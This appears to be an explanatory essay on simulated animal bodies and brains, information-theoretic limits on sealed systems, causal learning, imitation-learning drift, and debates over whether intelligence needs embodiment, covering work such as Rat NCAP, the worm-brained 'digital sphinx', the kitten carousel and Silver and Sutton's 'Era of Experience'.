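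The network had to perform a form of inverse dynamics, which meant taking the path the body should follow next and producing the forces to move it along that path. Harvard Gazette (2024) gives the example of reaching for a cup of coffee, in which the brain works out the arm's path and translates it into commands to the muscles. The trained network could also imitate behaviours it had not been trained on.

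The network's activity predicted the rats' recorded neural activity. According to the review *Embodied sensorimotor control*, it did so better than alternative models of what those neurons represent. The two regions may therefore be where a rat's brain computes inverse dynamics. By disturbing the network's internal variables, the team also found support for the minimal intervention principle from control theory, which holds that a good controller corrects only the errors that matter to the task.

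In August 2025 the team published a correction. Their software had been dropping some of the spikes from some of the neurons at regular intervals, and a quality filter had then discarded those neurons as unreliable. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, give the new counts:

| | 2024 paper | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons analysed, striatum | 1,249 | 2,654 |
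| Neurons analysed, motor cortex | 843 | 1,177 |
| Neurons predicted, striatum | 732 | 1,788 |
| Neurons predicted, motor cortex | 769 | 1,095 |

The bug had excluded more than half of the usable neurons in the striatum. With those neurons restored, the effects were about as large as before and the conclusions stayed the same. This makes it less likely that the result depended on which neurons passed the filter, but it isn't an independent replication, because the recordings came from the same rats.

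The study provides more evidence about what these regions compute than about how their circuits compute it. The network does not reproduce the wiring of the rat's brain, so none of its units corresponds to a known type of rat neuron.

### A rat with a spinal circuit

In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to close that gap, at least for walking. They improved the virtual rodent's body and gave it a controller, Rat NCAP, based on what biologists know about the mammalian spinal cord. The controller moves 31 of the body's 38 degrees of freedom.

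Each limb has a flexor unit, active while the leg swings forward, and an extensor unit, active while the foot is on the ground. The two inhibit each other, so they take turns. Other neurons connect the limbs through excitatory connections, which tend to make two limbs step together, and inhibitory connections, which make them alternate. The team took this rhythm circuit from earlier spinal models, set its timing to suit a rat, and then kept it fixed. Training changed only the parts that turn sensation into feedback and those that turn the rhythm into muscle commands.

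The simulated muscles are simple springs. At each joint, the torque is

$$\tau = a_{e} k_{e} (q_{e} - q) + a_{f} k_{f} (q_{f} - q)$$

where $q$ is the joint's current angle. The extensor muscle pulls the joint towards the angle $q_e$ with strength $a_e k_e$, and the flexor pulls it towards $q_f$ with strength $a_f k_f$. The controller sets the two activations, $a_e$ and $a_f$. Collecting terms gives

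$$\tau = K(q^{*} - q), \qquad K = a_e k_e + a_f k_f, \qquad q^{*} = \frac{a_e k_e q_e + a_f k_f q_f}{K}$$

So the pair behaves like one spring with an adjustable stiffness $K$ and an adjustable resting angle $q^{*}$. The controller moves the joint by activating one muscle more than the other, and stiffens it without moving it by raising both activations in proportion. When the team trained the same circuit with other ways of driving the joints, the muscle-like arrangement earned the most reward and kept closest to the target speed. Commanding torques directly gave the worst results, and the limbs followed disorganized paths.

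The team trained the model at six target speeds, from standing still to one metre per second, with rewards for holding the speed and for standing in a sensible posture. They used no recordings of rats. The model learned to stand, walk, trot and bound. When the researchers steadily raised the speed command within a single run, it switched from walking to trotting to bounding, although they had trained it only at fixed speeds. Ordinary neural networks trained with the same rewards scored no better and sometimes worse, and they moved with unnatural postures and gaits. Evidently, reward alone wasn't enough to produce ratlike movement, and the spinal structure made the difference.

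The model's steps match those of rats in several ways that its training did not reward. As it speeds up, each foot spends less time on the ground, while the time in the air hardly changes. Its step frequency is within the range biologists have measured. But its steps are too long at intermediate speeds, and its knees and elbows bend too little as the legs swing forward.

The circuit contains recognizable types of neuron, so the researchers could silence specific types. In mice, removing a type called V0v eliminates the trot, and removing the related V0d as well leaves bounding as the only coordinated gait. When the researchers silenced both types in the model, it also bounded instead of trotting. Silencing V3 neurons left the trot intact.

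This match is weaker evidence than it might seem, because removing these neurons already had the same effect in the rhythm circuit before it had a body. The new finding is that the effect persists when the circuit works through trained connections, muscles and legs. Bhattasali and colleagues also acknowledge that existing data can't determine the strengths of the connections in the rhythm circuit, and that training finds one of probably many plausible solutions for the remaining parts. To check whether the trot depended on finely tuned strengths, they multiplied the strengths by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the trot remained the dominant gait.

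### The digital sphinx

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a simulated animal that could not be biologically accurate. They attached the connectome of the nematode worm *C. elegans* to the simulated body of a fly. The worm has 302 neurons and no legs, and it moves by wriggling. A fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons in total.

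Sensors in the fly's body measure the angles of its legs and body and how fast those angles are changing, giving 148 numbers in all. The team fed random combinations of these numbers into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally responds to touch, chemicals or posture. The activity spread through the worm's network, where the number of synapses set the strength of each connection and the neurotransmitter set its sign. An artificial network, called the decoder, then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into torques for the 42 actuators in the fly's six legs.

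The team trained the decoder by reinforcement learning to imitate recordings of real walking flies. Training changed only the decoder, not the worm's connections or the random wiring. The training software, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) present in *MIMIC-MJX*, is a serious research tool. Its developers include Brunton and Abe, as well as Aldarondo and others from the virtual rodent project.

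The sphinx walked very well. Its joint angles followed those of real flies, and its legs moved in the right order. Its worm neurons were also active in neat cycles that matched the timing of its steps. Still, Brunton and colleagues conclude that the sphinx reveals nothing about worms or flies.

An older technique in machine learning, reservoir computing, explains how this can happen. It uses a recurrent network, one whose neurons feed back into one another, and leaves the connections inside that network untrained. In its basic form,

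$$x_{t+1} = \tanh(W x_t + W_{\text{in}} u_t) \qquad\qquad y_t = W_{\text{out}}\, x_t$$

where $u_t$ is the input at time $t$, $x_t$ is the activity of all the neurons in the network (the reservoir), and $y_t$ is the output. The engineer picks the connections $W$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ at random and never alters them. Training changes only $W_{\text{out}}$, the readout.

A random network responds to inputs much as a pond responds to pebbles. The ripples at any moment carry traces of all the pebbles thrown in over the last several seconds, and an observer who had learned to read them could work out when and where each one landed. The pond only has to respond differently to each pebble and take a while to settle, so it needs no special structure for recording them. The network turns its recent inputs into a rich mixture, and the readout learns which parts are useful.

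In the sphinx, the signals from the fly's legs are the input, the random wiring serves as $W_{\text{in}}$, the worm's connectome serves as $W$, and the decoder is a more powerful readout. Walking is cyclic, so the signals from the legs are cyclic too, and they drive cyclic activity in the worm's neurons. This explains the impressive neural activity. The decoder needs enough variety in that activity to tell which part of the stride the legs have reached, and it can learn the rest.

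### What the reviewers said

The journal eLife publishes its reviewers' reports with the paper. The editors judged the evidence for the basic claim solid, but the reviewers found several weaknesses.

The most practical complaint was that the study lacked controls. Brunton and colleagues write that a randomly connected network could do the job as well as the worm's, which is the central claim of the reservoir explanation, but they didn't test one. A reviewer asked them to shuffle the connectome's connections, or to replace it with a random network or some other simple system. If the sphinx walked worse with shuffled connections, something in the worm's wiring would be helping. Shiu and colleagues had run a control of this kind on their fly brain model.

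Two reviewers doubted that the sphinx is as meaningless as its makers say. A worm wriggles rhythmically, and a fly also walks rhythmically, probably with the help of central pattern generators. The decoder may have found a real rhythm in the worm's circuit and converted it into steps. That would still be a poor model of a fly, but it might be worth studying how a network turns a simple rhythm into coordinated walking. One of the reviewers also suspected that the result would be harder to repeat with behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. Brunton and colleagues showed only walking, so it is unclear how far their warning applies to other behaviour.

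Another objection was that the target was vague. Eon had published no scientific paper, so the sphinx's makers had to choose their own task and training method. The sphinx isn't a replica of Eon's fly, but in both, a part trained on real walking produces the steps. A reviewer pointed out that the warning also applies to more careful academic projects, and to any model with enough adjustable numbers, however it was trained.

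One reviewer asked how anyone would have known that the model was bad if it hadn't been made bad on purpose. Suppose a team had used a fly's connectome, connected the senses correctly and trained a decoder in the same way. The walking might look just as good even if the connectome contributed no more than a pond would. Another reviewer suggested that a meaningful solution might rely on only a few neurons, whereas the sphinx relies on many, but nobody has shown that this works as a test.

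### When behaviour is enough

In the original Turing test, a machine passes if a human judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, make an influential proposal for an "embodied Turing test", which judges artificial animals by behaviour alone. A robot or simulated animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living one. Each species has its own test, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Zador and colleagues suggest working up from worms and flies through fish and rodents to primates, using recordings of each animal's natural behaviour as the standard. By their account, no AI system was close to passing in 2023.

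The sphinx wouldn't pass the embodied Turing test either, because it only reproduces recorded walking, whereas a fly also grooms, feeds, courts, escapes and copes with situations it has never met. An eLife reviewer remarked that imitating a stretch of recorded movement may not be very demanding. The test requires much more, and passing it would be a considerable achievement.

Still, the test doesn't exclude absurd mechanisms. A fly with a worm's brain would pass if a good enough decoder made it do everything a fly does. Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pocket watch in *Virtually Impossible*, their critique of using virtual humans to study real ones. After a few hours of observation, anyone could write a short program that draws a watch face and moves the hands correctly. But the program wouldn't explain how the watch works, and it couldn't predict what happens when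 someone tightens the hairspring, drops the watch in water or forgets to wind it.

Whether this matters depends on what the simulated animal is for. Zador and colleagues want better AI, so a simulated beaver would serve their purpose even if it built dams differently from real beavers. The same goes for a film studio that needs a convincing horse. Researchers also train software to track real animals by using artificial videos of simulated bodies, in which every joint angle is known. The videos have to look right, but what moves the body doesn't matter. Kugele and colleagues themselves recommend research on "animats", simple artificial creatures that succeed if they meet their own needs in a simulated habitat, whether or not they resemble any real species.

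Lifelike behaviour isn't enough to support a claim about the nervous system, such as that a connectome produces walking or that a brain region computes forces, because many different internal mechanisms can produce the same walk. The whole model needn't be realistic, though. Wang-Chen and Ramdya note that cylinders for legs may be good enough for studying walking, whereas grooming may need an accurate body surface because the legs rub against it. Detailed muscles may matter for a study of reflexes but hardly at all for a study of how an animal chooses between actions. The part that the claim is about has to be right, and so do its connections to everything else. Brunton and colleagues stress those connections because a nonsensical link between two accurate models makes the whole simulated animal nonsensical.

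### Checking a model against the animal

Testing a model on facts that weren't used to build it partly answers the reviewer's question about undetected bad models. The virtual rodent's makers trained it on movements and then compared it with neurons. Bhattasali and colleagues rewarded speed and then measured how long each foot stayed on the ground. Shiu and colleagues tuned their brain model using sugar-sensing neurons and then tested it on other taste neurons. The sphinx can't be tested this way. If silencing one of its worm neurons made it limp, there would be no real animal in which to check the result.

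These tests vary in how much they prove. During rhythmic behaviour, almost any network that receives signals from the legs will have activity that rises and falls with the steps, and so will many neurons in a real animal. The two will therefore correlate even if the network only responds passively to those signals. The virtual rodent's result is stronger than a correlation alone because the recordings covered a range of behaviours and the network outperformed other explanations of the same data. It would be stronger still if the network also outperformed a random one driven by the same signals from the body.

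Intervening in the animal is a more severe test, because there is no particular reason to expect a model that only follows the rhythm of the legs to predict what happens when an experimenter silences one type of cell. Wang-Chen and Ramdya would like simulations to run during an experiment, estimate what the researcher can't measure, and help choose what to try next. At present, researchers use a simulation to come up with an experiment, then spend months doing it in living animals.

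Such experiments are necessary even when a model has a lot in common with what it represents. Mice are mammals with genomes much like ours, yet Kugele and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 8% of the cancer treatments that had looked promising in animals succeeded in people. A simulated rat has far less in common with a real rat than a mouse has with a human.

Rat NCAP has produced a testable prediction. When Bhattasali and colleagues gradually turned down the V0 neurons instead of removing them, the model kept trotting until the neurons' activity fell to about 35% of normal, and it had switched to bounding by about 10%. Removing the neurons, as biologists have done in mice, can't show whether the change is gradual or sudden. An experimenter would have to weaken them in stages, by killing some of the cells or making them less excitable, and film the animal at each stage. If the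 animal's trot faded steadily from the start, the model's account of how these neurons keep the legs alternating would be wrong, no matter how much the model's walk looks like a rat's.

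## What a system can and cannot learn without sensing or acting

The first premise of the argument against sealed systems is that a system without sensors gains no information about the world beyond what its makers built in. This is a theorem under a suitable definition of information.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory measures information as a reduction in uncertainty. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely answers is correct. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits by which learning $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$.

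Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $S_0$ the state of a sealed simulation when it starts, and $S_t$ its state after $t$ steps. The program computes $S_t$ from $S_0$, perhaps with random numbers that are unrelated to the world. The data-processing inequality then guarantees that

$$I(W;S_t) \le I(W;S_0)$$

The proof is short. There are two ways to add up the information that both states together carry about $W$:

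$$I(W;S_0) + I(W;S_t \mid S_0) \;=\; I(W;S_t) + I(W;S_0 \mid S_t)$$

The second term on the left is the information about the world that the later state adds for someone who already has the starting state. It is zero, because that person could run the program, using their own random numbers where it needs any. The last term on the right can't be negative, so the later state can't carry more information about the world than the starting state did.

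Suppose the question is whether a certain mango on a market stall is ripe today, and the chances are even. The answer is worth one bit. A sealed simulation can model mangoes down to the cell and still guess right only 50% of the time, whether it runs for a second or a century. A cheap sensor that errs 10% of the time provides

$$1 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

This is well short of 0.9 bits because nobody can tell which readings are wrong. A second sensor with independent errors raises the total to about 0.74 bits.

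Built-in knowledge helps, up to a fixed limit. If the makers had recorded that seven in ten mangoes are ripe at this time of year, the simulation could answer "ripe" every time and be right 70% of the time, but running it for longer would not improve its accuracy. Knowledge of things that change also goes out of date. Suppose the makers checked the mango just before starting the program, and each day there is a 10% chance that the stallholder swaps a ripe mango for an unripe one or the reverse. The record gives 0.53 bits of information about the mango now on the stall after one day, and 0.03 bits after a week.

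A simulation meant to be isolated from the world can easily take in information from it without anyone noticing. Many programs use the computer's clock to seed their random number generators, which makes the clock a sensor, though only for the time. Researchers can introduce more information. If a researcher runs a thousand versions of a simulated fly and keeps the one that walks most like a real fly, that choice adds information about real flies to the simulation.

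### Information that computing makes usable

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, is the obvious objection. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that classical theories of information account for it poorly. In Shannon's theory, a process without randomness produces no information. The other standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and a fairly short program containing the rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning method can produce the trained network. By either measure, the network contains almost no information, yet its weights take up megabytes and it plays better than any person.

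Both measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so AlphaZero's training adds nothing, but an observer with limited computing power has to work the moves out.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure for observers with limited abilities. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction methods that an observer can use. Their V-information from $X$ to $Y$ is

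$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any method in $\mathcal{V}$ achieves when predicting $Y$ from $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the same without $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information.

Their example is an intercepted message in code. By Shannon's measure, the coded text carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, since unlimited computing could break the code. The coded text carries almost no information for an observer who can only read ordinary language. Decrypting it creates usable information, so V-information violates the data-processing inequality.

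Part of the inequality still holds, though. Xu and colleagues prove that if $X$ and $Y$ are independent, the V-information between them is zero. Decryption can reveal the plans only because someone who knew them wrote the message. The state of a sealed simulation that started with no information about the mango stays independent of the mango however much it computes, so no prediction method can use that state to predict anything about the mango.

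Epiplexity, the 2026 measure, separates what an observer can learn from what will always look random to it. Among all programs $P$ that run within a time limit $T$, take the one that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$:

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P}\,\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\}$$

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity as the length of the winning program and call the second term time-bounded entropy. A long record of coin tosses has a great deal of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best model is a short program that gives heads and tails equal probability.

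The researchers tested the measure on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that all update at each step. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and its two neighbours'. They ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, which the models learned almost at once. Rule 30 produces apparent noise, and the models made no progress on it. Rule 54 produces structures complicated enough to be worth learning, so the models kept improving with more computing power. All three rules are equally short. Computation can therefore create something to learn from very little, but whether it does depends on the rule.

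A second experiment used rule 30 again, this time for only four steps on 32 cells, and hid $h$ of the starting cells from the model. The model learned something that the program generating the data doesn't contain, apparently a way of eliminating candidates for the hidden cells as the output came in. The computing needed to learn this grew exponentially with $h$. But even when the model was fully trained, its loss settled at $h$ bits, because the hidden cells were as unpredictable as $h$ coin tosses.

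So the inequality limits what a system can learn about contingent facts, which could have turned out otherwise, such as whether the mango is ripe or which ship is in port. In practice, it does not stop the system from working out the consequences of rules it already has, such as whether White can force a win from a given position. The mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026 also required working out such consequences.

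Many useful questions require both calculation and measurement. Predicting an eclipse takes the laws of motion and some measurements of the Moon's position, but once someone has made those measurements, a program that receives no new data can predict eclipses for centuries. In a weather model, small errors in the starting measurements grow, so without new data its forecasts soon contain information only about the climate.

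The simulated flies are also a mixture. When Shiu and colleagues' brain model predicted that a group of taste neurons would suppress feeding, it used information about real flies that was already in the connectome but that nobody could read there. This is consistent with the inequality. But testing whether the prediction was right required an experiment on living flies.

None of these measures specifies what the learned structure is about. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task.

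### Watching and intervening

A sensor settles the question of the mango, but some facts stay hidden from anyone who only watches. Suppose an observer checks a large amount of fruit for wasps and for softness, and finds this:

| | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Wasps | 45% | 5% |
| No wasps | 5% | 45% |

Wasps and softness go together 90% of the time. The wasps may soften the fruit by biting it. Or ripening, which the observer can't see, may both soften the fruit and attract the wasps, which do no damage. Either explanation could produce exactly this table. After a million pieces of fruit, the observer would know the percentages to a few hundredths of a point and still have no evidence for one explanation over the other.

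An experimenter can find out in an afternoon by putting wasps on fruit chosen at random. In the first world, 90% of that fruit goes soft. In the second, only 50% does, because the experimenter now decides where the wasps go and ripening no longer has any say in it. If nine out of ten go soft, the evidence favours the first world by

$$\frac{0.9^{9}\times 0.1}{0.5^{10}} \approx 40 \text{ to } 1$$

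If only five do, it favours the second by about 165 to 1.

Researchers who study causation write the two quantities differently. $P(\text{soft} \mid \text{wasps})$ is the chance that fruit is soft when one finds wasps on it, which is 90% in both worlds. $P(\text{soft} \mid do(\text{wasps}))$ is the chance that it is soft when somebody has put wasps there. The causal hierarchy theorem generalizes the example by showing that observations alone almost always leave some questions of the second type unanswered.

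Watching is sometimes enough if the watcher can add assumptions, for instance about the form of random disturbances. It is also enough if somebody else does the experiment, because an onlooker who knows that the experimenter chose the fruit at random learns as much from the result as the experimenter does. The case for acting is therefore that somebody must intervene, though not necessarily the learner.

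Human writing is full of reports of experiments, so systems trained on text learn from many experiments they did not run. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn to do science just by reading about earlier experiments. They built small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, and different causal links each time. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to push one variable as high as possible. A network learned to copy the expert from recordings, without acting during training.

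In none of the recorded worlds did D affect E. The researchers then put the network in new worlds where D was an important cause of E and let it act. It ran its own experiments, found the connection and used it to score close to the best possible result. It matched the expert's choices much better than simple rules based on correlations did. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked the five that mattered, it also experimented correctly on combinations of variables that were never tested in the recordings.

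A follow-up showed that the network had to intervene in the new world at test time, because observing it wasn't enough. By copying, a system can evidently learn how to experiment, but it can't learn the results of experiments that nobody has done.

### What an adaptable agent must contain

In the fruit example, a system that only recorded the table could predict soft fruit well as long as nothing changed. If a farmer put up wasp nets, it could not predict whether there would be less soft fruit. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general version of this. Roughly, any agent that keeps making good decisions across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

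Their proof reads the model off the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent bets on whether a piece of fruit is soft, knowing only what somebody may have done to it. With probability $q$ they froze it hard, and otherwise they put wasps on it. If $p$ is the chance that putting wasps on fruit leads to soft fruit, the fruit is soft with probability $(1-q)p$. A perfect agent bets on "soft" until this falls to one half, which happens at

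$$q^{*} = 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

If wasps soften fruit ($p = 0.9$), the agent switches its bet to "hard" when $q$ passes about 0.44. If they do nothing ($p = 0.5$), it bets on "hard" as soon as $q$ is above zero. Anyone who sees only the bets can therefore work out $p$. With enough mixtures of this kind, Richens and Everitt recover the causal diagram of everything that affects the agent's success, including factors the agent never observes.

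The agent can fall slightly short of the best possible score, but the recovered model will then be slightly wrong, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall, and may miss some weak causal links. The other assumptions are stronger. The agent must cope with shifts in every relevant variable, although it is told what the shift is. Its decision must not change the environment in a way that affects its score. This condition allows a doctor sorting patients by risk but excludes most robots, though the two researchers expect the proof to extend to the excluded cases. Finally, the best decision must depend on the environment.

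A successor deals with agents that do change their surroundings. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ steps such as "reach the door, then open it, then find the engineer". If its chance of success is never less than $1-\delta$ times the best possible, then its choices determine the probability $P$ of every transition in the environment to within

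$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ pushes a door that opens half the time. If the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, its choices reveal the probability that the door opens to within 7.5 percentage points. If it can handle goals of 10,001 steps, the margin is 0.75 points.

An interrogator again offers the agent a choice, this time between making the door open at most $k$ times in a series of pushes and making it open more than $k$ times. The agent must signal its choice with its first move. A capable agent picks the option it is more likely to achieve, so the value of $k$ at which its choice switches shows how often the door opens.

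This theorem assumes that the environment is finite, its rules never change, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent sees everything. It doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action, which can act perfectly without its choices revealing any of the probabilities. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) has since removed two of the assumptions, so the result also holds for agents that choose their actions partly at random or see only part of their environment.

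An agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals in a familiar environment than to handle a changed one. If two things always change in the same step, the agent can plan well without knowing which causes which, until somebody interferes with one of them.

These theorems establish what a capable agent must contain, but not how the agent must acquire it, so they don't prove that an intelligent system must act in the world. A sealed system could have a causal model because its makers built one in, or because it learned one from records of other people's experiments.

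The theorems do show that if the training data leave the direction of causation open, as the fruit table does, no training method will produce an agent that copes with every change. Richens and colleagues conclude that where nobody can model a domain well enough in advance, an agent will have to do some of its learning while working in the real world, at whatever speed that allows.

### Why a copy drifts

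Copying an expert can also go wrong when the expert's recordings contain no errors. A good driver stays in the lane, so recordings of good driving include very few examples of getting back from the verge. A learner that copies the driver will eventually make a small mistake and end up somewhere the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the copy chooses wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert encounters, its total loss over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by an amount of order $\varepsilon T^2$.

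The error grows with the square of the journey's length because mistakes last. If a copy goes wrong once in a thousand steps and never recovers, it will spend an average of about 5 steps off course on a 100-step journey and about 19 on a 200-step journey, nearly four times as many. If each mistake affected only one step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The paper's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. The learner first imitates the expert's recorded actions, then drives by itself while the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The researchers add these labelled situations to the data, retrain the learner and repeat. Under suitable conditions the extra cost is then of order $u\varepsilon T$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to that cost if the expert takes over immediately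 afterwards. On an ordinary road $u$ is small, because an expert can steer back within a few steps. Beside a cliff $u$ may be as large as $T$, and DAgger then loses its advantage over copying the recordings alone. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier methods.

Later work suggests that the problem is milder when the learner chooses from a fixed list of actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that a different training objective can stop the penalty from growing with the length of the task. The problem can be much worse with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a joint, which robots usually have. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some such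 tasks the error of a broad class of copying methods grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when the copy is nearly perfect on the expert's own data. Changing the learning procedure doesn't help in the worst cases, so engineers have to change what data they collect or how the controller issues its actions.

A simulator can provide the correction that a copy needs. The simulated rat that imitated recordings moved its own body as it learned, so it practised in the positions its mistakes put it in. A simulation with no contact with the real world can therefore correct drift, but only drift that occurs under the simulator's physics.

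### The kitten carousel

The best-known evidence that animals need to act to learn to see is an experiment Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They reared kittens in the dark and brought them out in pairs into a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair could walk freely. The other rode in a carrier that was mechanically linked to the first kitten and copied its movements, so both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten caused the changes it saw.

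Held and Hein used ten pairs of kittens. Afterwards, the active kittens stretched out their paws when lowered towards a surface, avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff" (a sheet of glass over a drop), and blinked at approaching objects. The passive kittens failed these tests.

The result fits the case for intervening well. An animal that moves itself can match each command it sends to its legs with the resulting change in what it sees. The passive kitten saw the changes but had no commands to match them with. Its eyes worked, so it wasn't a sealed system, but it lacked the feedback loop between its own movement and what it saw.

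Still, the experiment is less decisive than its fame suggests. All three tests measure movement in response to sight, so a passive kitten might have seen the drop but not learned to connect seeing with stepping. Unlike a mere spectator, it may also have learned to ignore what it saw, because any efforts it made had no sensible effect on the scene. The psychologist Richard Walk and colleagues later argued from their own kitten experiments that attention could explain the difference just as well as self-produced movement could.

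Hein's own later account divides the process into stages. Kittens first learn to turn their heads towards what their eyes have found. Walking in the light then lets them build a map of the space around the body, and watching their own limbs lets them reach for things. Different kinds of feedback support different skills, so the carousel is evidence about how kittens learn to guide their steps by sight, not proof that perception in general requires action. It also doesn't show that a machine has to learn the same way.

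### The "Era of Experience" and the replies to it

In their April 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton turn several of these points into a research programme. They criticise what they call human prejudgement more than the lack of a body. Developers often train a language model by asking people to rate its answers, and a person can rate a cake recipe without anyone baking the cake. A system trained on such ratings can't discover a recipe that the raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from consequences, such as whether the person who ate the cake liked it.

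A rater who hasn't seen how a particular cake turned out can pass on only what they already believe about cakes. By the data-processing inequality, no amount of training on their ratings can add information about how that cake tasted. The rater's beliefs may well be mistaken, in which case training reproduces the mistake.

Silver and Sutton's broader warning, that an agent without such grounding becomes an echo chamber for what people already know, is harder to defend. Human knowledge has many consequences that nobody has drawn, as AlphaZero demonstrated for the rules of chess. Predicting what people write can also take more reasoning than writing it did. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story, a model has to work out the crime from the clues, whereas the author may have picked the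 murderer first. Lampinen's team also showed that a system can learn a method of experimenting from records and then apply it to cases the records don't cover. A system can therefore go well beyond its teachers on questions that the existing evidence already settles, but Silver and Sutton are right that other questions require new evidence from the world.

Another criticism concerns who decides what counts as success. Silver and Sutton suggest a network that turns a user's goal into a reward. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and adjust the mixture based on the user's satisfaction. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they don't explain which observations should become rewards, or which should take priority when two conflict. If someone starts getting up at five to run and sleeps badly as a result, their heart rate improves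 while their sleep score falls. More sensors would measure both changes more precisely but wouldn't settle which matters more. The post also questions the contrast between human language and experience, since a conversation can bring an agent new observations and disagreements while it is working.

Silver and Sutton interpret "environment" fairly loosely. For an agent looking for stronger materials, they would accept a reward based on figures from a materials simulator. Such a reward has the limits of any sealed simulation. The agent may find a new alloy if the simulator gets the relevant physics right, but it won't find out if the simulator is wrong about alloys. To find that out, somebody has to make the metal and pull it until it breaks. Silver and Sutton suggest that the time these tests take may naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

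## Whether intelligence needs a body or only something to check against

Someone has to pull a new metal until it breaks to find out how strong it is, but the AI system that learns from the test may not need a body. Some people who argue that AI must be embodied mean that intelligence needs a physical body, while others would accept a simulated one. Still others mean only that a system's internal states need grounding, a connection to the things they are about, which a body is one way to provide. Eon's fly has only a simulated body. AlphaProof has no body, but a proof checker rejects its mistakes.

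### The world as its own best model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist then at MIT, made the best-known case that intelligence needs a physical body around 1990. Earlier mobile robots sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, planned a route inside the model and then moved. They were so slow that the world could change before they finished. Brooks (1991) recalls in *Intelligence Without Reason* that one of them, the Cart at Stanford, failed because the sun moved and the shifting shadows disrupted its estimate of its position.

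In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed building robots without an internal model of the world. He writes that the world "is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot that senses the right things often enough has little need to remember them.

His group's robot Herbert wandered around offices taking empty soda cans from people's desks. A laser system found a can and steered the robot until its arm lined up with the can, but sent no message to the arm. Instead, the arm's controllers monitored the wheels and began moving the arm once the wheels stopped. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert would therefore also take a can that a person handed to it, because the program didn't depend on how the can got between the fingers.

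Brooks gives two reasons why a body is critical. The first is that only a physical robot properly tests a design. A researcher who uses a simulation can always argue that the simulated senses are realistic enough. With real robots, Brooks found that puzzles that had seemed to need clever reasoning rarely came up, while perception and movement, which had looked easy, became the main difficulties. He admits in a footnote that people can cheat with real robots too, by tidying the room. This is a good reason to distrust simulator results, but it concerns what engineers can know about a system. A controller that would cope with a real office has that ability even if nobody has tested it there.

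Brooks's other reason is about meaning. If a system's symbols are defined only by other symbols, the definitions never connect to anything beyond the symbols, and Brooks thinks only physical contact with the world can stop the regress. This is an argument for grounding, and it supports the need for a physical body only if nothing else can provide that grounding.

Brooks also argues from evolution. By his dates, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He infers that the hard part is producing an animal that can move about, sense its surroundings and stay alive, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple after that.

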